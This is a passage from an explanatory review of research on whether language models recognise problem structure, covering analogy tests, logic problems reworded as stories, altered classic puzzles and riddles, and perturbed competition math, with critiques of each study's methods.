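If a is true, the first clause requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false. If a is false, the last two clauses require c to be both true and false. In general, a 2-SAT problem has no solution exactly when some statement implies its opposite and that opposite implies the statement. The researchers could therefore build problems with a known answer and control the length of the chain of implications behind it.

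One study worded the same logical clauses in two ways. In the first, fixed templates turned each clause into a short sentence, for instance about people on a red or a blue team. In the second, a language model rewrote each clause as a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. Four reasoning models performed about equally well with all six templates, but their accuracy was about 25 points lower on the stories.

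Making the problems larger could lower accuracy even more. On problems built around a contradiction, like the example above, the four models averaged 92.5% with 5 clauses and 29% with 100. However, extra clauses also make the text longer, and answers that were cut off counted as wrong. With the number of clauses fixed, the effect of structure depended on the kind of problem. In one family, accuracy fell by about 10 points when the share of variables with only one possible value rose from 0% to 100%, a smaller drop than the stories caused.

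The stories change more than names, because a solver must also find each clause inside a paragraph before it can start on the logic. Es-sebbani and colleagues report that models can recover the clauses when a prompt asks for them, so much of the loss probably comes from models not extracting them unprompted. Some stories may also be faulty. A language model checked each paragraph against its clause, but if it missed errors in 1% of the paragraphs, about 40% of 50-clause problems would contain at least one wrong clause.

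Another experiment tested whether models recognize a repeated structure within a single problem. The researchers took 50 clauses and added a copy in which every variable had a new name, making 100 clauses. A solution to the first half therefore also solves the second once the variables are renamed. But these problems were about as hard for the models as problems with 100 different clauses, and the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. This is a very simple case of missed recognition, because the familiar problem was in the same prompt.

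## The same structure in a different story or subject

A disguised planning problem has the same actions and facts as the original under new names. Problems from unrelated stories can also share a structure. The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied this with the radiation problem. A doctor has rays that can destroy a tumour, but a beam strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so they meet at the tumour. People first read a story about a general who captures a fortress in the same way, by splitting his army into small groups that approach along different roads, and then attempted the problem.

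*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) reports that in one of these experiments, from 1983, 8 of 28 people solved the problem without a hint, and 14 of 28 solved it with a hint to use the story. The difference suggests that about six people could apply the story but hadn't thought of it. Psychologists call this a failure of retrieval, which means bringing a relevant case to mind. The 14 people who failed even with the hint had trouble with mapping, which means working out how the parts of the two cases correspond. The division is rough, since some people might have solved the problem on a second attempt without the hint.

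Surface features matter more for retrieving an analogy than for judging one. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) cites studies by Dedre Gentner and others in which surface similarity affected which cases people retrieved, although people prefer analogies that rest on shared relations. In a hypothetical example from Puranam and colleagues, a drone maker that plans to charge by the flight hour may think first of razors and blades, because both involve a durable product and a steady income. Rolls-Royce's jet engines are a closer match, because Rolls-Royce also keeps ownership, pays for maintenance and charges by use.

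### The letter-string dispute

Most tests of analogy in language models put both cases in the prompt, so they test mapping but not retrieval. In a letter-string puzzle, for example, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. Harder puzzles double the letters, reverse their order or put other letters between them.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had solved half the puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy without direct training.

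Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this ability would persist when the alphabet changed. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet in every prompt. As in the base-9 sums of Wu and colleagues, the procedure stayed the same and a familiar convention changed. On the simplest puzzles, people remained accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. On the harder ones, people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet, which left less room for a drop. In a comprehension check, the models could usually identify the letter before or after a given one.

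In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. One of their puzzles uses an alphabet that begins with x y l k w b f z t and has j r q a h v g m as its 11th to 18th letters. The solver is shown q a h v changing to q a h m and must change k w b f in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, from v (16th) to m (18th), so f (7th) becomes t (9th) and the answer is k w b t. A solver who sees this rule but miscounts will still get the puzzle wrong.

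GPT-4 reached roughly human accuracy on such puzzles once it could run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles whose rule involved neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 whose rule involved letters two places apart. Its accuracy was almost the same with a second shuffled alphabet, and it explained its correct answers accurately.

Many of the remaining errors were defensible. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, but only the sorted string counted as correct. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule of this kind. An earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell found a similar proportion among people's errors.

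The experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could find the rule in many puzzles of a kind it usually failed. It doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle, because GPT-4 could also reason at length when it had code, while the prompt without code told it to give only the answer. Testing it with long reasoning but no code would separate the effects of code and reasoning. On one type of puzzle, GPT-4 failed 9 times out of 10 because it assumed that two letters were neighbours instead of looking up their positions. Webb and colleagues blame its difficulty with counting, but it had a tool that could count and didn't use it.

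Counting is also an unlikely explanation for another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, because the task doesn't require finding a letter's place in a list. They used three-by-three grids of digits that follow a rule, with one cell left blank. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell made no difference to people but sharply reduced the models' accuracy. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either group.

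#### Children, adults and newer models

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave letter-string puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine and four newer models. Each person and model received five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented list of symbols, and the rules were the same in all three sets. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

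| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did better than the children in the Latin alphabet but worse with the symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter comes one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble finding neighbouring letters can't explain its fall from 68% to 46%. Llama had trouble with the symbols in both tasks, which fits the counting explanation.

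The models could write at most ten tokens, too few to work out a rule step by step. They may have been able to look up a letter and see a pattern, but not do both in one short answer. None of these letter-string studies included a reasoning model, which could have written out every position before answering.

Models can sometimes handle mappings between very different materials. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, asked people and models to complete lists such as this one:

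- square: C C C
- rectangle: c c c
- circle: C C
- oval: ?

The answer is c c, since a rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle. The best models matched people on such tasks, but were more sensitive to the order of the lines and struggled when the list included an irrelevant line, such as "pillow: A P".

### Stories with the same events but different causes

Gentner's research group wrote a set of stories to test whether a reader follows causes rather than events. In one, a teacher, Mrs Jackson, wants a pay rise. The principal raises his own salary but says there is no money for the teachers. Mrs Jackson is so angry that she sets fire to his office. The reader then chooses the more analogous of two stories about McGhee, a sailor who wants a few days on land.

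| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| What the captain does | Takes a holiday and keeps everyone else on the ship | The same |
| What McGhee does | Blows up the captain's cabin | Tries to blow up the captain's cabin |
| Why McGhee does it | Revenge for the captain's decision | Impatience, before the captain has decided anything |
| Why the crew must stay | The captain gives no reason | To repair the ship |

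Only the first story has the same causes as Mrs Jackson's. Both stories have nearly the same characters and events, so surface similarity gives little reason to choose one over the other.

In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 18 such problems, 100 times each. The correct story came first in half the attempts, and guessing would score 50%. They also had each model write hints about the stories and then choose with those hints in the prompt.

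| Solver | Plain prompt | With its own hints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |

The larger model in each family did much better than the smaller one and about as well as people. However, a much cruder method got 78% of the problems right. Inani and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then chose the candidate whose list was closer to the original story's. This method doesn't work out why anyone acted, so some of the answers may be guessable from the wording of the stories. If so, a score of 85% is weaker evidence that a model follows causes.

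The gain from hints may also be partly artificial. In the published example, the hints nearly give away the correct answer, and the prompt for writing them lists the correct story first. GPT models tend to favour the first option. Inani and colleagues cite Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT-4 scored 89% on such problems when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second, while the order did not affect people's scores.

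Rewording the correct story to make it look less like the original lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. Surface similarity therefore seems to help both somewhat. GPT-4 may depend on it more, but its accuracy fell only six points further than people's.

### Choosing between two earlier cases

Puranam and colleagues ran a strategic-analogy experiment in which a surface match could compete with a structural one. They compared GPT-4, as of September 2024, with 199 business students. Each student or run of GPT-4 read two stories. One described the radiation problem and its solution. The other explained why shipwrecked sailors used to believe that dolphins rescue people. Dolphins nudge swimmers in all directions, but only the sailors they pushed towards land survived to report it.

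Each participant then had to solve one of two problems. In the first, a factory on the coast can no longer afford to bring in supplies by sea, and neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything. The radiation story suggests splitting the supplies between road and rail. In the second, volunteers who completed a training programme became more productive, but productivity fell when the company made everyone take it. The dolphin story suggests that the earlier gains came only from volunteers who chose to stay in the programme. On the surface, the factory problem is more like the dolphin story than the radiation story, because the dolphin story also involves the sea.

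Some participants also received a hint that one of the stories could help. The table shows how many reached the intended solution.

| Problem | Students, no hint | Students, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3 of 48 | 4 of 46 | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Training | 12 of 59 | 17 of 46 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

GPT-4 almost always solved the training problem without a hint and never reported using the dolphin story. It had probably learned about this kind of sampling error in training, so its success is poor evidence of transfer. On the factory problem, GPT-4 could apply the radiation story but rarely did so without a hint, even though the story was in the same conversation. Gick and Holyoak's participants showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Results on the logic problems that came with a renamed copy of their own clauses showed a similar failure to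 use a structure already in the prompt.

Puranam and colleagues also recorded which stories participants said they had used. For each problem, one story was relevant and the other was not.

| | Claimed the relevant story | Claimed the irrelevant story |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no hint | 16 of 107 | 4 of 107 |
| Students, hint | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 |
| GPT-4, no hint | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4, hint | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

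With the hint, students claimed the relevant story about a third of the time, more than twice as often as the irrelevant one. GPT-4 claimed the relevant story in every run and the irrelevant one in all but one. Puranam and colleagues describe this as high recall and low precision, and suggest that models could propose analogies for people to check. But a solver that always claimed both stories would have perfect recall and 50% precision without telling them apart, so GPT-4's claims were no evidence that it could choose between them.

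GPT-4's solutions were better than its claims about which stories it had used. It found the intended answer to the factory problem every time it had the hint, although the instructions asked for as many solutions as possible, which favours a solver that writes long lists. It also suggested transporting goods with underwater drones and credited the idea to the dolphin story. Puranam and colleagues judged that most of GPT-4's false analogies rested on such surface similarities, while the students more often transferred the wrong causal structure. Surface errors weren't unique to the model, since one student proposed transport inspired by sea animals. A solver's claims are also imperfect evidence, because GPT-4 may have mentioned both stories only because the hint seemed to call for it, and a model's internal activity might reflect an analogy that its answer leaves out.

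### Matched science problems

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tested whether models that solve a problem in one school subject also solve a matching problem in another. Their test set, IsoSci, contains 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The problems in each pair come from different subjects and are meant to have the same solution steps but require entirely different knowledge, such as different formulas. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that a model that solves one problem and fails the other must lack knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

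In the first problem of one pair, a liquid flows at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm wide, and the solver must find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. In the second, a gas passes through a membrane at a constant overall rate. Where the area is 4 cm², 0.12 moles pass through each square centimetre per second, and the solver must find the rate per square centimetre where the area is 6 cm².

| Step | Pipe (physics) | Membrane (chemistry) |
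|---|---|---|
| What stays constant | Speed × area | Flow per cm² × area |
| Ratio of the areas | (2/3)² = 4/9 | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| Answer | 18 × 4/9 = 8 m/s | 0.12 × 2/3 = 0.08 |

The match is close but not exact. The pipe problem gives widths, which the solver has to square to compare the areas, while the membrane problem gives the areas directly. A solver who forgets to square the widths will choose 12 m/s, which is one of the options. The two problems also rely on nearly the same principle, so they require almost the same knowledge.

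Other published examples raise more serious doubts. One pair matches the ideal gas law with the acidity of a weak acid, and the two solutions have little in common beyond recalling a formula, substituting values and calculating. Another pair uses the same theorem from statistics to find the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, with one problem about people's oxygen intake and the other about the concentration of a salt solution. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.878, so a model that solves the second problem correctly would be marked wrong.

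Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second problem of each pair, and it and two other models judged the results. The judges also noted whether each answer seemed correct, but the rule for accepting a pair ignored this. Two experts checked a sample. They agreed with each other about 17 of the accepted pairs, and thought 1 of those should have been rejected. This suggests that most accepted pairs do match, but the experts' criteria didn't include whether the answers were correct.

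#### Results with and without reasoning

The table compares accuracy on IsoSci with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

| Model | IsoSci | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 36.9% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 36.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off | 62.2% | 61.1% |
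| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on | 61.8% | 59.6% |

Abdaljalil and colleagues take o3-mini's low score on IsoSci as a sign that it is worse at recalling knowledge. Its other results make this doubtful. On the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, o3-mini beat GPT-4o mini by 65% to 44%, but on easier multiple-choice physics questions from another test it lost by 44% to 72%. It is unlikely to know graduate physics but not undergraduate physics, so the way the researchers extracted its answers may have lowered its score.

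Switching reasoning on within the same model is a fairer comparison, and it made almost no difference to overall accuracy on IsoSci. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with reasoning off, and missed 20 it had solved. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the counts were 8 and 9. These changes could be noise, since no model was rerun under unchanged settings. The prompt told the models to think step by step in both conditions, so the comparison shows only what extra reasoning adds to ordinary written steps. Qwen3-32B gave no valid answer to almost a third of the problems in each condition, which makes its result hard to interpret.

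Abdaljalil and colleagues then looked at which problems improved, counting a gain whenever the reasoning version solved a problem that the standard version failed. They also included two comparisons between different models. Of the 69 pairs with any gain, 63 (91%) had a gain on only one problem. They conclude that reasoning mostly helps models recall and use facts about a subject, because a better grasp of the solution procedure should help with both problems.

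The 91% doesn't support this conclusion, because gains were so rare that few pairs would have had two by chance. If the same number of gains had fallen on problems at random, about two pairs would have had gains on both problems, and about 97% of the pairs with any gain would have had only one. Six pairs had gains on both, which is more than chance predicts, although four of them come from a single comparison, between QwQ-32B and Qwen 2.5-72B. A pair also can't show gains on both problems if the standard version already solves one of them. A better test of transfer between subjects would be whether a model that solves one problem in a pair is more likely to solve its partner than a different problem of similar difficulty from the same subject.

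## Familiar puzzles whose structure has been altered

In a classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and starts walking along an edge. They avoid a collision only if they all go in the same direction. That happens in 2 of the 8 equally likely cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues changed the puzzle in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) so that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". No two ants can now meet head-on, so the probability is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still answered 3/4.

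This is false recognition. Structure-preserving variants can't reveal it, because the familiar method still works on them. That method also works on the word problems to which Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses, so those problems can't reveal it either.

### Small changes to competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 problems at the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard variant of each, changing as few words as possible while ensuring that the answer changed. The original method still solves the simple variant but not the hard one.

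In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must present second, which has a probability of 1/3. The answer is therefore 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

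Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this variant in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. The old calculation is still a useful step, so the model's mistake was stopping there.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant | Drop from original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 points |
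| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 points |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 points |

The reasoning models lost fewer points on the hard variants than the standard models. In the closest comparison, the Thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 7 fewer points than the standard version. However, the hard variants reduced the odds of success by about 71% for the Thinking version and 73% for the standard one. Reasoning training may therefore have made the model better at mathematics without making it less sensitive to the changes.

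The drops don't measure false recognition alone, because the hard variants are also more difficult to solve than the original problems. Huang and colleagues required that the variants take more advanced skills to solve, and common edits raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large to try every case. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes the added complexity. Kernel rewrites of Putnam problems have the same weakness.

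To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. After solving an easier form of a problem, o1-mini failed the hard form in 56 cases and Claude in 115. If the inspected errors are typical, memorised methods caused about 22 of o1-mini's failures and 29 of Claude's, or 8% and 10% of the full set of problems. They make up a larger share of o1-mini's errors because it made fewer errors of other kinds.

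In some of the errors that Huang and colleagues call memorisation, the model uses a correct method. The task in one original problem is to find all integers that satisfy an equation. The hard variant changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. o1-mini failed this variant in 5 of 20 attempts. Each time, it correctly found both solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer, as the original problem required.

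Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example, which seems to have helped more than it misled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% on the simple variants and from 39% to 49% on the hard ones. o1-mini solved 24 hard variants it had missed without the example, but missed 24 it had solved. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to the example, which may lead a model to use the old method. But they did not rerun the models without the example, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. For 14 of the 15 models they compared, the original problem was a better example for the hard variants than a random problem from the same subject.

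### Classic puzzles made easier

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. Many of the variants are easier than the originals, so added difficulty can't explain why a model fails them. They tested five small open models and six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in versions from October 2024 to May 2025. The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, the open models scored between 22% and 50%, and no model reached 60%.

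The table shows the results for the six company models, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divided into "thinking" and "non-thinking" models.

| Non-thinking model | Thinking model | Solved only by the non-thinking model | Solved only by the thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 29.5% | o3, 59.7% | 3 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58.4% | 18 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 54.4% | 25 | 37 |

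The thinking models did better, but each also differs from its non-thinking partner in other ways, so the gains may come from size or newer training data rather than from reasoning. The difference between the two Claude models could also be due to chance. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues claim that people do much better than any of the models, but they report no solving rate for people. Their human evaluators graded the models' answers.

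It is also unclear what the variants have in common. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe them as keeping the reasoning structure of the original while changing superficial details and the answer. The ant puzzle doesn't fit this description, because the argument about eight equally likely cases no longer applies once every ant walks clockwise. The structure also changes in a variant where a man must measure out 4 litres to escape but one of his jugs already contains 4 litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything. If other variants change only the numbers, the familiar method still works on them, and a model that fails may not have recognized the problem type or may have miscalculated. A single score for all 149 variants doesn't separate these errors.

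Some variants are also badly worded. In one, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the usual version, the lions haven't eaten for years and are dead. The models chose the lions and claimed that three days without food would have killed or disabled them, a clear case of false recognition. But the expected answer is the room with the fires, apparently because a fire in a fireplace is harmless. A solver who reasoned carefully about the lions could still get this puzzle wrong.

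### Comparing models with and without reasoning

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning training more directly in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by comparing standard models with reasoning versions of the same or a closely related model. They used 80 puzzles based on ten classic ideas and 84 altered problems from MATH and the AIME competition. In one puzzle, a new car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the driver can take an empty one. In the classic version, every room in an infinite hotel is full, and the guests have to move to make room for a new arrival.

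The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts at each question.

| Standard and reasoning version | Puzzles, standard | Puzzles, reasoning | Altered MATH, standard | Altered MATH, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 67.7% | 37.2% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off and on | 64.5% | 38.0% | 53.5% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 73.3% | 52.8% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
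| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 65.9% | 65.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 40.9% | 34.8% |

Reasoning lowered the puzzle scores of both Qwen3 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 20 to 31 points. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ-32B did better than its standard counterpart. Reasoning training can therefore make a model more likely to answer the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, but it doesn't always do so. The scores are less precise than 80 questions would suggest, because a model that misreads one classic idea may fail several puzzles based on it.

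The written reasoning shows how a model can abandon a correct reading of a problem. One puzzle changes the rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A standard model answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the correct answer as too trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

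Jang and colleagues emphasise a different score, which counts only attempts where the model seems to have understood the conditions. A language model judges this by checking whether the opening of the attempt resembles the reference solution. A short answer that resembles the reference solution is usually correct, so this filter probably removes many of the standard models' failures. It removes few attempts by most of the reasoning models, because their long openings nearly always contain something that resembles the reference solution. On the puzzles, QwQ-32B has a slightly lower filtered score than Qwen2.5-32B (39.1% to 40.9%), although it solved more of them. The table above uses plain accuracy, which avoids this problem.

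When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made the model answer, its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. In contrast, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH problems rose with more reasoning, from 26.5% at the lowest setting to 38.5% at the highest.

The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results, because three of the six altered mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples are faulty:

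- The first is to solve (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- In the second, the letters a to i stand for the numbers 1 to 9, a to f are six consecutive numbers in some order, and the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The published solution gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is only 1/84.
- The third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value.

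A language model wrote these variants, and another model and a person checked them. A hasty solver is more likely than a careful one to agree with the first answer key, so if that key is wrong, reasoning may look more harmful than it is. The puzzles have much simpler answers, so this kind of error is less likely to affect them.

### Whether the model suspects a misprint

A person who knows the ant puzzle might well assume that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" is a mistake. One of the three models wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". If most people who send such a sentence have mistyped the original, restoring it is helpful, especially when the response states what was changed. Jang and colleagues also found that their models' written reasoning sometimes attributed an unusual condition to a typing or translation error.

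The objection is weaker when the altered problem reads naturally. Nothing in the round-table variant looks like a misprint, so a model that answers 1/12 has misread or ignored the condition. The objection is also weaker for one of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, in which they state outright that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs). A reasoning model treated even this statement as a typo and gave the usual solution.

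Clear instructions offer a better test. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typographical errors and to follow the conditions as written. They tried three versions of this hint, and the table shows results for the most effective one.

| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME | Altered MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, no hint | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Reasoning on, best hint | 42.7% | 40.5% |
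| Reasoning off, no hint | 43.4% | 47.1% |

Jang and colleagues stress that the model kept falling back on familiar reasoning. But the best hint removed nearly all of the performance gap between reasoning on and off for the AIME problems, and more than half of it for the MATH problems. Much of the extra harm from reasoning in this model may therefore occur because the model suspects a misprint. The evidence is weak, since each figure has a margin of several points and choosing the best of three hints overstates its effect. The hint also included an instruction to follow the conditions, which could help a model that had overlooked them.

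Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer warning. Their prompt told models to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and standard interpretations, and check the answer against the question. It also allowed them to say that information was missing. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points for the open models and by about 10% for the company models. The researchers refined the prompt using failures on benchmark problems, so the gains may be smaller on new puzzles. Even with the warning, the best open model solved only 56% of the variants. Most of the remaining errors probably weren't polite corrections of the user's text, although small models may simply be unable to solve some of the puzzles.

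### Riddles without the trick

More recent models still make this error. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the days add up. Nine models answered each version of every riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered three original and three altered riddles.

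| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, although they changed the default setting only for Qwen3.5. The results therefore don't show whether reasoning training would help.

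To test for memorised riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and their scores on the altered versions differed by 51 points. Evidently, a model can memorise a riddle and still correctly answer a version that no longer contains the trick.

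Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational because text that looks like a riddle nearly always contains one. They answer that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick. The wording of some altered riddles makes the objection stronger than they allow. In one, a boat is full of people, there is more than a single person on board, and the solver must explain how this is possible. There is nothing to explain, so it is reasonable to look for a hidden meaning. But people who saw the same wording were far less likely to look for one.

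The comparison with people is also limited, because most participants probably didn't know the riddles and so had no stock answer to resist. They solved only half of the original riddles, and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who said they knew them.

### Practised methods in people

People do become fixed on methods they have practised, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. In a famous series of experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people problems about measuring out water with three jars. The same method, filling the second jar and then pouring off the first jar once and the third jar twice, solved all the practice problems. He then gave them problems like these:

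| Jars | Amount needed | Practised method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 49 and 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 28, 76 and 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42 (fails) | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Many people who had practised the long method kept using it on problems like the one in the first row, and many got stuck on the one in the second. People without the practice usually found the short method. Strictly, only the second problem is a structure-changing variant, because the practised method still works on the first. Luchins also had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. As with the warnings to language models, this helped some of them but not all.

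The human effect appeared after a few minutes of practice, while a classic puzzle and its solution may have appeared many times in a language model's training data. Huang and colleagues came closer to what Luchins did when they put the original solution in the prompt, and there the example helped more often than it hurt. A closer human counterpart to the altered riddles would teach people the originals and then give them the versions without the trick.

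## Models asked to sort problems or name their type

Tests that alter riddles or rename variables measure recognition indirectly, by whether the model answers correctly. Researchers can also test recognition directly by asking a model to group similar problems, as Chi and colleagues asked physicists and students to do in 1981, or to name the type of a single problem.

### GPT-5's card sort

In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer asked GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to sort 60 multiple-choice questions by similarity of solution, following the 1981 study. The questions came from the final exams of two courses he had taught in 2008 and 2009, and he uploaded them all at once. GPT-5 sorted them into 18 categories.

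| First-semester exam | Questions | Second-semester exam | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces and Newton's laws | 8 | Circuits | 6 |
| Energy, work and power | 5 | Optics | 6 |
| Rotation and torque | 3 | Electrostatics | 5 |
| Fluids and buoyancy | 3 | Modern physics | 5 |
| Thermodynamics and heat | 3 | Magnetostatics | 3 |
| Kinematics | 2 | Induction | 2 |
| Oscillations | 2 | Waves and electromagnetic radiation | 2 |
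| Momentum; waves; units; administrative | 1 each | | |

The counts add up to 59 because the published list omits question 7 of the second exam.

Kortemeyer considered a category good if it didn't rest on a surface feature, as "car problem" would, and wasn't so abstract that it hid real differences, as "energy conservation" would if it covered both mechanics and electricity. He found that GPT-5's categories lie between these extremes and concluded that the result is not novice-like.

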